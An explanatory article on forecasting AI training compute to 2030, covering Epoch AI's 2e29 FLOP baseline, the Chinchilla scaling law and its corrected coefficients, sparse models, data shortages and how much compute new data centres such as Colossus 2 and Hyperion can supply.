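# How far data centres, multi-site training and new kinds of data could shift AI compute and data forecasts

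## What is being forecast, and from what baseline

Developers train a large AI model by running it over an enormous amount of data and gradually adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. The scale of training depends on how much computation the developer uses and how much data the model can learn from. Both have grown exponentially, and models have improved fairly steadily along with them, so many forecasts of AI progress begin by projecting these two inputs forward.

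The baseline projection comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. Its 2024 report, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, concluded that a training run of about 2e29 operations (a 2 followed by 29 zeros) would likely be feasible by the end of the decade. That is about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Larger data centres, better chips, training across several sites and new kinds of data could all change this projection, although it already takes some of them into account.

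### The quantities, on one real model

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, makes a good example because Meta published its size and its training set-up. The model has 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training changes. It learned from text cut into tokens, the units in which a model reads; one token is about three quarters of an English word. The cost of training is a count of floating-point operations (FLOP), single additions or multiplications. In a dense model, where every parameter takes part in handling every token, each token costs about two operations per parameter for the prediction and four more for working out the corrections. So:

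training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Epoch AI estimates that training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8e25 FLOP, which by this formula means about 15.6 trillion tokens. This estimate can be checked against the hardware. Meta used 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 72 days, and an H100 can do about 1e15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. At full speed the cluster would have done about 1e26 FLOP, so the run's utilisation, the share of the chips' peak it achieved, was about 38%.

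Training reduces the loss, the average error of the model's next-token predictions. If the model gave probability p to the actual next token, its error on that token is −ln p, in units called nats. A loss of 2 nats per token means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%. Scaling laws are formulas fitted to many past runs. They predict the loss from the number of parameters and training tokens, and can be used to find the best way to split a compute budget between the two. A run with the best split is called compute-optimal. The best-known rule, named after DeepMind's model Chinchilla, is about 20 tokens per parameter. Meta used nearly 39, which takes more training compute to reach the same loss but produces a smaller model that needs less compute to run.

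FLOP counts don't reflect improvements in training algorithms. If a better method reaches the same loss with a third of the computation, a run of 1e26 FLOP achieves what used to take 3e26, and forecasters call the larger figure effective compute. The baseline of 2e29 is plain FLOP, without this adjustment. It is 3.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B.

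### The trend, and where the largest run stands

Half of the baseline is simple extrapolation. Epoch AI started from Llama's 3.8e25 FLOP and applied growth of 4.1x a year for six years, which gives about 2e29 FLOP.

The growth rate is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated in November, puts growth in training compute for frontier language models at 5x a year since 2020, and Epoch AI's summary of its findings gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. From the same starting point, six years of growth at 5x a year leads to 6e29 FLOP, and at 6x to nearly 2e30. Tripling the compute of the 2030 run would change the forecast slightly less than raising the growth rate from 4x to 5x a year for those six years.

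Actual training runs have departed from the trend. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, took 4.6e26 FLOP, about five times what the 4.1x trend gives for that date. Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5e26 FLOP. A year later Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run, although the trend line had by then passed 6e26. OpenAI had increased training compute by about 100x with each whole-numbered GPT generation, but a separate Epoch AI analysis found that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expects a return to the trend, "though perhaps not for long".

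According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, companies were using their chips for experiments and algorithmic efficiency before committing to long training runs. Grok 4 shows why. xAI had pretrained it on more data than any other model of the time, yet evaluators did not rate it much higher than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. One suspicion is that it lacked algorithmic improvements that other labs had made, in which case its large lead in FLOP gave it only a small lead in effective compute.

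All these figures are outsiders' estimates. Epoch AI estimated Grok-3's training compute from its training time, its hardware and xAI's own statements. When a language-model developer publishes too little information, Epoch AI often infers compute from benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. A larger, unannounced training run could well exist.

If 5e26 is still the record at the end of 2026, it must grow 400-fold in four years, or about 4.5x a year, to reach 2e29 by the end of 2030. So the pause has erased the early lead, but the baseline is still within reach. The next milestone is 1e27 FLOP, which the 4.1x line crosses in late 2026. This milestone is the subject of the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a forecasting question open until June 2027.

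### From physical limits to a number

The extrapolation gives the training run that developers would attempt if they kept to the trend. Epoch AI then checked whether they could carry it out. It considered four limits separately, estimated the largest run each would allow in 2030, and used the smallest of the four estimates as the overall limit.

For power, the calculation starts from the electricity that American data centres are likely to have, subtracts what other uses will take, and assumes the best-supplied company can use about a quarter of the rest for a single training run. It then converts that power into FLOP using energy efficiency and the length of the run. For chips, the calculation projects production growth of 30% to 100% a year, limited mainly by advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, and again assigns a share to one developer. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, each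 with the computing power of one H100. Sixteen million H100-equivalents, running for six months at 40% utilisation with 8-bit arithmetic (which doubles their speed), deliver 2e29 FLOP.

For data, the report adds up text, images and video as effective tokens, meaning the number of fresh text tokens that would help training as much. It then applies the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Parameters and tokens rise together under that rule, so compute rises with the square of the data, and ten times the tokens can support a run with 100 times as much compute. This is one reason the range for data is so wide.

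Latency, the least familiar limit, restricts how many updates a training run of fixed length can make, however many chips the developer owns. Each batch of data has to pass through the model's layers in sequence, forward and back, and the next batch has to wait for the update. Larger batches help only up to a critical batch size, beyond which they save little time.

Epoch AI gave most inputs low, middle and high values, based partly on evidence and partly on its own judgement, and drew correlated samples from them. The ranges below are its 80% intervals, and the last column shows them divided by the baseline.

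| Limit | What sets it in 2030 | Largest feasible run (FLOP) | Multiple of 2e29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 1e28 to 3e29 | 0.05 to 1.5 |
| Power, several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2e28 to 2e30 | 0.1 to 10 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 | 0.5 to 25 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion effective tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 | 0.3 to 1,000 |
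| Latency | Time per update and length of run | 3e30 to 1e32 | 15 to 500 |

Power is the tightest limit and chips the next, and together the limits allow a run of about 2e29. This matches the extrapolated trend partly by luck, since the two figures measure different things, and it leaves the trend little room to spare. Every range except the one for latency also starts below 2e29, so a disappointing outcome on power, chips or data alone would be enough to put the largest run below the baseline.

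The 2024 report is also about what is feasible, and it leaves open whether anyone will spend the hundreds of billions of dollars that such a run requires.

### What changed in 2025

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind and published in September 2025, forecasts that the feasible run will happen. It argues that trends should continue unless there is an obvious reason for them to stop, and it finds no such reason before 2030 in power, chips, data or latency. The main uncertainty is then whether capabilities will improve enough, and soon enough, for investors to keep paying.

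The main forecasts are that training compute will grow 4x to 5x a year, that the largest training run will reach about 1e29 FLOP by 2030, and that this run will use 1,000 times the compute of today's leading models. The last two are consistent only if "today's leading models" means models trained with about 1e26 FLOP. A run of 1e29 FLOP would use only 200 times the compute of Grok 4. The growth rate is uncertain enough that forecasts of 1e29 and 2e29 FLOP don't meaningfully disagree.

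The change in run length matters more. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI expects run length to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. In a 2025 report, Epoch AI doubts that runs will lengthen much at all. Chips and algorithms improve so fast that a competitor who starts later can overtake a very long run, and recent frontier runs seem to have settled at around two months.

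That weakens one step in the older power calculation. Epoch AI had estimated that the on-trend training run would need 6 gigawatts. It divided a 5,000-fold increase in scale by 24, which combined a factor of 4 from more efficient chips, 2 from 8-bit arithmetic and 3 from longer runs. Without the factor of 3, the same run needs about 17 gigawatts. That is still within the range of 2 to 45 gigawatts for several sites, but about twice the 2024 report's central estimate of 8 gigawatts.

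The 2024 report also assumed that a company could put up to 80% of its chips into training when a large run begins, but the later report finds that inference, the running of finished models, has been getting 60% to 80% of compute. If inference kept that share during the largest run, the power and chip limits would fall by a factor of two to four. It may not, because a company can move chips to training for a few months, which is what the 80% figure in the 2024 report was meant to describe.

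*AI in 2030* predicts that public human text will become scarce, perhaps before 2027, but gives more weight to training on data that models generate, especially worked solutions to problems with checkable answers. This training comes after pretraining and may soon use as much compute. It needs little human text, so the size of a training run depends less on how much text is available.

### On the trend, above it, or beside the point

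People who say that a new data centre or source of data "changes the forecast" may mean that it keeps the trend going. Growth of 4x to 5x a year comes from such developments, so a forecaster who adds them on top counts them twice. Epoch AI's forecast of 2e29 FLOP already includes chips that do 1.28x more work per watt each year, the move to 8-bit arithmetic and training across several sites. If these arrive on schedule, the baseline becomes more credible but does not change.

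To raise the forecast above the trend, a development has to exceed what the baseline already assumes and ease the tightest limit, and somebody has to pay for the larger training run. Even then, the next limit soon restricts the gain. For example, if power allows a run of 2e29 FLOP and chips allow 9e29 (the 2024 report's median for chips), ten times the expected power makes the largest feasible run only 4.5 times larger, because chips become the limit.

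Other developments would raise limits that training runs were not going to reach. If power limits a run to 2e29 FLOP, cutting network latency to a tenth would not allow a larger one, because latency would not have mattered below 3e30 FLOP. More data would not change the central forecast either, since data is not the constraint at the middle of its estimated range. Near the bottom of that range, at 6e28 FLOP, data would stop the run before the median power supply did. Images or synthetic text would then keep growth on trend, so extra data is still useful as insurance.

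These distinctions will get harder to apply as the decade goes on, because training runs are growing faster than the supply of chips. The computing power of newly sold AI chips grows about 2.5x a year, according to Epoch AI's dashboard, while that of training runs grows 5x. Runs can outpace supply only by taking a larger share of it. They have room to do so now, since Epoch AI put a frontier run at about 2.5% of installed capacity in 2025 and estimates that the leading laboratories together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. But a share that doubles every year goes from 2.5% to a quarter, the most that the 2024 report's central case allows one run, by early 2029. After that, the chip supply would have to grow 4x to 5x a year to sustain the trend, so a building boom well beyond today's rate would only maintain it.

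## How compute and data enter a loss prediction

The most widely used scaling law is the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted to experiments at DeepMind:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and L the loss in nats per token. The other five symbols are constants that the researchers estimate from past runs.

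E is the irreducible loss, the average error that even a perfect predictor would make. Most sentences can continue in several reasonable ways, so such a predictor would often give the actual next token a probability well below 1. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. The exponents α and β set how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow. If α is 0.35, for example, using ten times as many parameters cuts A/N^α by 55%.

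### The experiments behind the formula

An earlier scaling law had instead led developers to train very large models on relatively little data. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, and concluded that this approach made the best use of compute. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. The large models that followed had between 137 billion and 530 billion parameters, but developers trained most on about 300 billion tokens.

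Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate which model size gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. In the first, they trained each model size for four different lengths of time and noted which size did best at each level of compute. In the second, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. In the third, they fitted the formula above to all the final losses together. All three methods suggested that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate as compute increases.

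DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same compute as Gopher, its earlier model, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement with the earlier law partly on its training schedule. Training usually makes smaller and smaller adjustments towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every model, so a loss they read partway through was worse than a short run with a schedule planned for its length would have reached. Many of their models were also so small that the way parameters are counted matters. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, mention a later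 analysis in which α rose from 0.135 to 0.366 once N included the parameters that represent the vocabulary.

### Splitting a compute budget

Because training compute C is about 6ND, adding 1% to the parameters costs as much as adding 1% to the tokens. The first change lowers the loss by about α% of the parameter term, and the second by about β% of the data term. If one of these gains were larger, the developer could lower the loss by moving compute towards it. At the best split they are therefore equal:

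α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Replacing D with C/(6N) and solving for N, then doing the same for D, gives:

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, both powers of C are one half, and a budget 100 times larger should buy ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. Putting the best N back into A/N^α shows that the parameter term falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The data term stays in a fixed proportion to it, so the whole reducible loss falls at that rate:

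L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With the corrected coefficients below, this exponent is 0.178, so ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 34%, to 10^(−0.178), or 66%, of its previous value. The original coefficients give an exponent of 0.155 and a cut of 30%. Halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the compute with the corrected coefficients and nearly 90 times with the original ones.

These percentages apply only to the reducible part of the loss, which is small. For the 3.8e25 FLOP that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, the corrected formula puts the best split at about 620 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, and predicts a loss of 1.892 nats, of which only 0.075 is reducible. Ten times as much compute lowers the reducible part to 0.049 and the total to 1.867. The probability that the model typically assigns to the correct token rises from 15.1% to 15.5%. A later section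 discusses how such a small change affects a model's abilities.

### What was wrong with the original coefficients

The third method's coefficients imply about 70 tokens per parameter at the best split, but DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the first two methods. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a replication by Epoch AI, identified the cause of this discrepancy.

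DeepMind's data wasn't available, so *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* recovered 245 training runs from a figure in DeepMind's paper. The position of each dot gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. The replication left out five runs with very few tokens per parameter and refitted the loss formula to the other 240.

There were two mistakes. The DeepMind team had averaged the prediction errors over all runs instead of adding them up, and the smaller value triggered the fitting program's convergence test before it reached the best coefficients. The team confirmed this. The paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

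Stopping early also made the results look far too precise. The paper gave an 80% interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the power of C in the formula for N. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs.

The table shows both sets of coefficients. The original values are the unrounded ones from comments in the paper's source file. The last four rows are calculated from the coefficients using the formulas above.

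| | Original fit (2022) | Replication (2024), with standard error |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |
| Power of C by which reducible loss falls | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Cut in reducible loss from 10x compute | 30% | 34% |
| Best tokens per parameter at 3.8e25 FLOP | 85 | 17 |
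| Reducible loss at 3.8e25 FLOP | 0.118 nats | 0.075 nats |

The replication has a steeper exponent than the original fit but predicts a smaller gain from further scaling. Its E is higher, which leaves less loss to remove, so it predicts that the next tenfold increase from Llama's budget would lower loss by 0.025 nats, compared with 0.035 in the original fit.

The replication matters beyond the one paper because much later work had used the faulty coefficients. Besiroglu and colleagues list several examples, including some of Epoch AI's own research and a popular essay that used them to argue that language models were running out of data. The new coefficients are also uncertain, and at 1e26 FLOP and above they are consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. A Shape of Code blog post, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), also reported errors in how the replicators had extracted the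 data.

### How well the data pin down the formula

Since then, researchers have checked both the coefficients and the shape of the formula. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter has held up fairly well. Schaeffer and colleagues noticed that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper differ by up to 15.2% from those implied by its own descriptions of the models. They refitted the formula with three versions of the counts, and neither the coefficients nor the ratio of tokens to parameters changed meaningfully.

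The rule is less reliable when developers derive it for a new model. Many laboratories use the second DeepMind method, which fits a parabola to the losses at each compute budget. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the real curve isn't a parabola. Unless α equals β, the curve is lopsided, so the method puts its lowest point in the wrong place, and poorly centred model sizes can increase the error. On Meta's published Llama 3 runs, the parabolas gave about 60% more tokens than a direct fit of all five coefficients. The fitting method may therefore account for some of Llama's 39 tokens per parameter.

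This hardly matters for a forecast of loss. Czech and colleagues estimate that the mistake would waste 6.5% of Llama's training compute. The replication's coefficients give a similar estimate for a different set of data. With them, Llama's actual split raises the loss by about 0.001 nats compared with the best split, as much as losing 6% of the compute would. The loss changes slowly near the best split, so a developer can miss it by a factor of two and still do almost as well.

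E and the exponents are a more serious problem. E has a standard error of 0.03 nats, which is 40% of the reducible loss at Llama's budget. It is even less certain under a more flexible formula. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) fits such a formula to the Chinchilla data and puts E at 1.459, with a 95% interval from 0.422 to 1.879. According to Czech and colleagues, A and B are hard to determine even from perfect data, because changing either barely affects the fit. A forecaster should therefore take all five coefficients from the same fit rather than combine, say, one study's exponents with another's B.

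Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much this vagueness affects a forecast. They took four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data and Llama 3's, and fitted the formula in the standard way. They then searched for other coefficients that matched the runs at least as well. At 300 times the compute of the largest run in each set, the most optimistic and most pessimistic of these fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

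Better fitting would remove some of that disagreement, because the standard procedure often stopped well short of the best fit. But on artificial data, two fits both within 1% of the best still differed by a factor of about 75. Forecasts for 2030 also extrapolate much further than 300 times. A run with DeepMind's largest model and its largest number of tokens would have taken about 5e22 FLOP, so the baseline of 2e29 is about 4 million times the compute of anything in the original experiments. The range of 30% to 34% for a tenfold increase in compute covers only the difference between two fits to much the same data, and the real uncertainty is much wider.

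### Whether parameters and data act separately

The Chinchilla formula adds the parameter term to the data term, which means that an extra billion parameters lower the loss by the same amount however much data the model has seen. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this at Meta on two large sets of runs and found it to be wrong. More data made extra parameters more useful. The standard formula worked well in the middle of the range but was off by several percent where a model had far too many or far too few tokens for its size. Their alternative raises the sum of the two terms to a power k:

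L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

When k is 1, this formula is the Chinchilla law. The fitted k was between 0.31 and 0.45 on the two main sets of runs. On one set, the average error fell from 5.2% to 0.7% for runs beyond the fitted range in both parameters and tokens, but on the other it barely improved. On a loss of 2 nats, a 5% error is 0.1 nats, which is more than the reducible loss that the replication predicts at Llama's budget.

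The same derivation gives the best split, and the reducible loss now falls as C^(−kαβ/(α+β)). With the coefficients that Videau and colleagues report, ten times the compute cuts it by only 15% to 21%, compared with 25% to 31% when they fit the Chinchilla law to the same runs. The new formula partly offsets this difference by giving a lower E, and so a larger reducible loss to cut. For the runs that Meta trained itself, E falls from 1.75 to 1.14. No run was large enough for the loss to level off, so it is unclear from the data whether the remaining loss is a fixed floor or will keep falling slowly.

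On the original Chinchilla data, k is much closer to 1 and both formulas predict about equally well, so the case for the new formula is weak. It seems reasonable to keep the simpler formula for forecasts, but to trust it less when parameters and data grow at very different rates.

### Sparse models

The formula describes dense models. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers consist of many alternative blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The model can therefore have far more parameters than it uses on any one token, which are called its active parameters. Training compute C is about 6 × active parameters × tokens, but the loss also depends on the total number of parameters.

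*Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) extends the Chinchilla law with the sparsity S, which is the fraction of experts that stay inactive. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) gives the formula as:

L(N, D, S) = e + a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1−S)^λ + d/((1−S)^δ × N^γ)

N is now the total number of parameters. The first three terms are the Chinchilla law, the fourth is a penalty for high sparsity, and the last makes the effect of sparsity depend on model size.

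Sparsity helps because it reduces the compute needed per parameter. Roughly a share 1−S of the parameters is active, so the compute budget is C ≈ 6(1−S)ND. With the Chinchilla terms alone, a model with S = 0.9 would behave like a dense one with ten times the compute, and its reducible loss would be about a third lower. The other two terms change that gain. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fits a formula of the same form to new runs and reports that, at every compute budget tested, more sparsity still reduced the loss, while raising the best total number of parameters and lowering the best number of active ones.

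Keeping sparsity constant from one model to the next would shift the loss curve down without making it much steeper, so in a forecast it works like a one-off increase in effective compute. The size of the gain depends on the formula used, and no formula is settled. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* proposes an alternative formula that counts active parameters and expert size separately, and reports a better fit on its own runs.

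### When data stop growing

So far, both parameters and tokens have grown with compute. If a developer runs out of new text and puts all additional compute into a larger model, the parameter term keeps shrinking but the data term stays constant. The loss then approaches E + B/D^β as the model grows.

The table starts from Llama 3.1 405B's size and its 15.6 trillion training tokens and applies the replication's coefficients. The middle column keeps the number of tokens fixed, and the right-hand column shows the best split between model size and tokens for the same compute.

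| Compute, relative to Llama 3.1 405B | Reducible loss, tokens fixed (nats) | Reducible loss, best split (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 10x | 0.051 | 0.049 |
| 100x | 0.040 | 0.033 |
| 1,000x | 0.035 | 0.022 |
| No limit | 0.031 | 0 |

If the amount of data stays fixed, the first tenfold increase in compute brings almost as much progress as a balanced run would, partly because Llama had more tokens than the best split between parameters and data required. At 1,000 times the compute, the model has 405 trillion parameters but has made only three quarters of the progress of a balanced run. Even an infinitely large model would do no better than a balanced run with about 130 times Llama's compute and some 110 trillion tokens. A shortage of data therefore has little effect at first, but eventually removes nearly all the value of further compute.

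The coupled formula also has a floor, and under it the shortage can limit improvement sooner. If the two terms inside its brackets are equal, removing the parameter term would halve the reducible loss when k is 1, but would cut it by only 24% when k is 0.4. The choice between the two formulas matters most in this situation.

A developer short of text would train on the same text more than once. The Chinchilla law does not cover repeated data, because the runs it was fitted to used less than one full pass through the data. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds a penalty for repetition.

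### Which losses can be compared

All the losses in this section are for DeepMind's training text, divided into tokens by DeepMind's tokeniser, so another laboratory's model could have a higher loss and still be better.

A model's loss depends partly on the text, because some kinds are easier to predict than others. Hoffmann and colleagues tested Chinchilla on many collections of text and found a loss of 0.337 bits per byte on computer code, 0.675 on books and 1.111 on mathematics problems. The loss on mathematics problems was more than three times the loss on code. E also varies with the text. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), the Chinchilla formula gives an E of 1.857 for Wikipedia text and 1.367 for Cosmopedia, a collection of text written by a language model.

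The tokeniser matters because the loss is an average per token. Suppose a model has a loss of 2 nats per token, and each token covers four bytes of text. A tokeniser with five-byte tokens would give an equally good model a loss of 2.5 nats, since each token now contains more that the model has to guess. Researchers can correct for this by dividing by the length of the text:

bits per byte = nats per token ÷ (0.693 × bytes per token)

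Both models then score 0.72 bits per byte. This correction works only if both predict the same text and neither was trained on it. Chinchilla trained on more than four times as many tokens as Gopher, so its training data was more likely to include the test passages. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore gave more weight to exams and question answering.

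## How much training compute new data centres add

The C in these formulas depends on how many chips a developer can run together and for how long. In September 2024 the largest AI data centre was xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, with the computing power of about 100,000 H100 chips. xAI has since become part of SpaceX and is now called SpaceXAI. By May 2026 the largest was Meta's Prometheus, at about 760,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's latest figures, from November 2026, put Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's second Memphis site, at 1,475,000.

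Epoch AI calculates that the record for computing capacity at an AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of 3.3x a year. This is somewhat faster than the growth of leading AI supercomputers between 2019 and 2025, when their computing capacity doubled every nine months. The record for electrical power has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Power grows more slowly than computing capacity because newer chips do more computation per watt.

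Few owners publish what is inside their buildings, so Epoch AI works from satellite images and building permits. It estimates how much power the hardware can draw from the visible cooling equipment, then converts this to computing power using the efficiency of the chips the owner mostly buys. For the record-holding sites, Epoch AI expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true capacity four times out of five, and within three months of the true opening date. The trend is based on only ten of these data points. When Epoch AI varied them at random within their margins of error, most of the growth rates fell between 2.3x and 5.1x a year, so the record could be growing more slowly or faster than the baseline's 4.1x.

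### Which projections have slipped

Epoch AI also projects how each site will grow. The table compares the November figures with Epoch AI's projections from June 2026 and its late-2025 projection for Colossus 2.

| Site | User | Projected H100-equivalents | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI and tenants | 1.1 million by July, 1.4 million during 2026 | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI | 1.0 million by November | 1,019,000 |
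| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 820,000 by late June | 818,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | OpenAI, Microsoft | 740,000 by mid-June | 769,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 1.0 million by October | 770,000 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | Not named | 990,000 by mid-November | Outside the top five |

The first four sites have reached their projected size. Prometheus has barely grown since May. Cedar Rapids is probably late too, since its projected 990,000 would have made it the third largest site. So far, its delay is well within the six months that Epoch AI allows for such a project.

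The gigawatt milestone has slipped further. Quartz (2026), citing Epoch AI's research, reported that five data centres of a gigawatt or more would come online during 2026. By November, Colossus 2 and New Carlisle each had over a gigawatt of computing hardware. Abilene had 824 megawatts, or about a gigawatt with cooling and other overheads. So two of the five had reached a gigawatt, or three if overheads are included.

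Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Google DeepMind's Goodnight should reach 2.0 million H100-equivalents in October 2027, Cedar Rapids 3.5 million in November and Meta's Hyperion 3.7 million in January 2028. Projections from late 2025 put Hyperion and Microsoft's Fairwater at about 5 million each on completion. Hyperion's 3.7 million may be an intermediate stage rather than a cut to the planned total.

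### From chips to a training run

Converting a site's capacity into training compute takes one multiplication:

training compute = chips × speed per chip × utilisation × seconds

Hyperion could supply about 1e28 FLOP to a 100-day training run at 16-bit precision. Epoch AI defines an H100-equivalent by its speed at 8-bit precision, about 2e15 FLOP per second. An H100 runs half as fast at 16 bits, so Hyperion's 3.7 million H100-equivalents have a peak speed of about 3.7e21 FLOP per second at that precision. At 30% utilisation they deliver 1.1e21 FLOP per second, or 9.5e27 FLOP over the 8.64 million seconds in 100 days.

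These assumptions are mid-range. Meta achieved 38% utilisation with Llama 3.1 405B. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15% to 35% for pretraining on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and connections. A 100-day run is longer than the two months typical of recent frontier runs but much shorter than the nine months Epoch AI treats as the practical maximum.

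The next table applies the same assumptions to each site and compares the result with the baseline on the day the run would end. The baseline here is the 4.1x trend from Llama 3.1 405B.

| Site and start of run | H100-equivalents | 100-day run (FLOP) | Baseline at end of run (FLOP) | Multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, September 2024 | 100,000 | 2.6e26 | 6.5e25 | 3.9 |
| Prometheus, May 2026 | 760,000 | 1.9e27 | 7.6e26 | 2.6 |
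| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1,475,000 | 3.8e27 | 1.5e27 | 2.5 |
| Goodnight, October 2027 | 2.0 million | 5.1e27 | 5.0e27 | 1.0 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids, November 2027 | 3.5 million | 9.0e27 | 6.0e27 | 1.5 |
| Hyperion, January 2028 | 3.7 million | 9.5e27 | 7.2e27 | 1.3 |

For now, single data centres are large enough for frontier training runs. Colossus 2 could repeat Grok 4's run of 5e26 FLOP in under two weeks. But the margin is shrinking, because the compute of the largest site grows only about 3x a year from Colossus 1 to Hyperion. By early 2028 the largest site could exceed the baseline by about 30%. If training compute grows at 5x a year instead, Hyperion could supply less than two thirds of the compute for the on-trend run. The new data centres therefore mostly provide compute that the baseline already assumes, and add little beyond it.

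A six-month delay would more than erase that 30% lead. The baseline doubles every six months, so if Hyperion opened in July 2028 instead of January, a 100-day training run there would use only about two thirds of the compute the trend predicts.

The late-2025 projections also included an estimate that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Running them for 100 days would give 6.4e27 FLOP, close to the baseline for early 2028. Cedar Rapids is the only site due to be that large by the end of 2027, and no AI developer is publicly known to have a claim on it.

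The comparison is sensitive to the assumptions. The baseline forecast's 2e29 FLOP run assumes 8-bit arithmetic, 40% utilisation and six months of training. With those settings, Hyperion could deliver 4.6e28 FLOP, nearly five times as much as with the more cautious settings used here. With the cautious settings, the 2030 run would need about 78 million H100-equivalents instead of 16 million. Using the baseline settings for a new site and the cautious ones for the runs it is compared with would therefore show a nearly fivefold gain due only to the difference in settings.

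### Why a site's capacity is not one run

To stay on the baseline, Meta would have to use about three quarters of Hyperion for a single 100-day training run, which would be difficult for several reasons.

A data centre may not be one machine. Epoch AI counts buildings within about 10 kilometres of each other as one site if they have the same owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. One site can also have several users. Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor also use Colossus 2. So the owner of the largest site has chosen to rent out much of its computing power instead of training the largest possible model.

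Customers compete with training for the rest. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, April 2026) reported that Anthropic's servers couldn't keep up with demand, which left paying users with outages and usage limits. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of the year. Moving chips from customers to training for 100 days loses revenue, and the loss is larger when capacity is short.

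Developers also use a large share of their compute before a final training run, to test ideas at smaller scales, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimated what share of three companies' research and development compute spending went to the final training runs of released models. Their estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was 9.6%, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, whose stock-market filings disclosed their spending, the estimates were 22.6% and 12.3%. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model whose training cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

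These are shares of spending, and the shares of operations are probably higher, since experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does. They also leave room for a large run, because ten percent of a year's research compute equals the entire research fleet for 36 days, or a little over a third of it for 100 days. Still, a company owns far more compute than it puts into one model. OpenAI's computing power grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents during 2025. At 30% utilisation, this fleet could have done about 8e27 FLOP over the year, and Grok 4's training run would have taken 6% of that.

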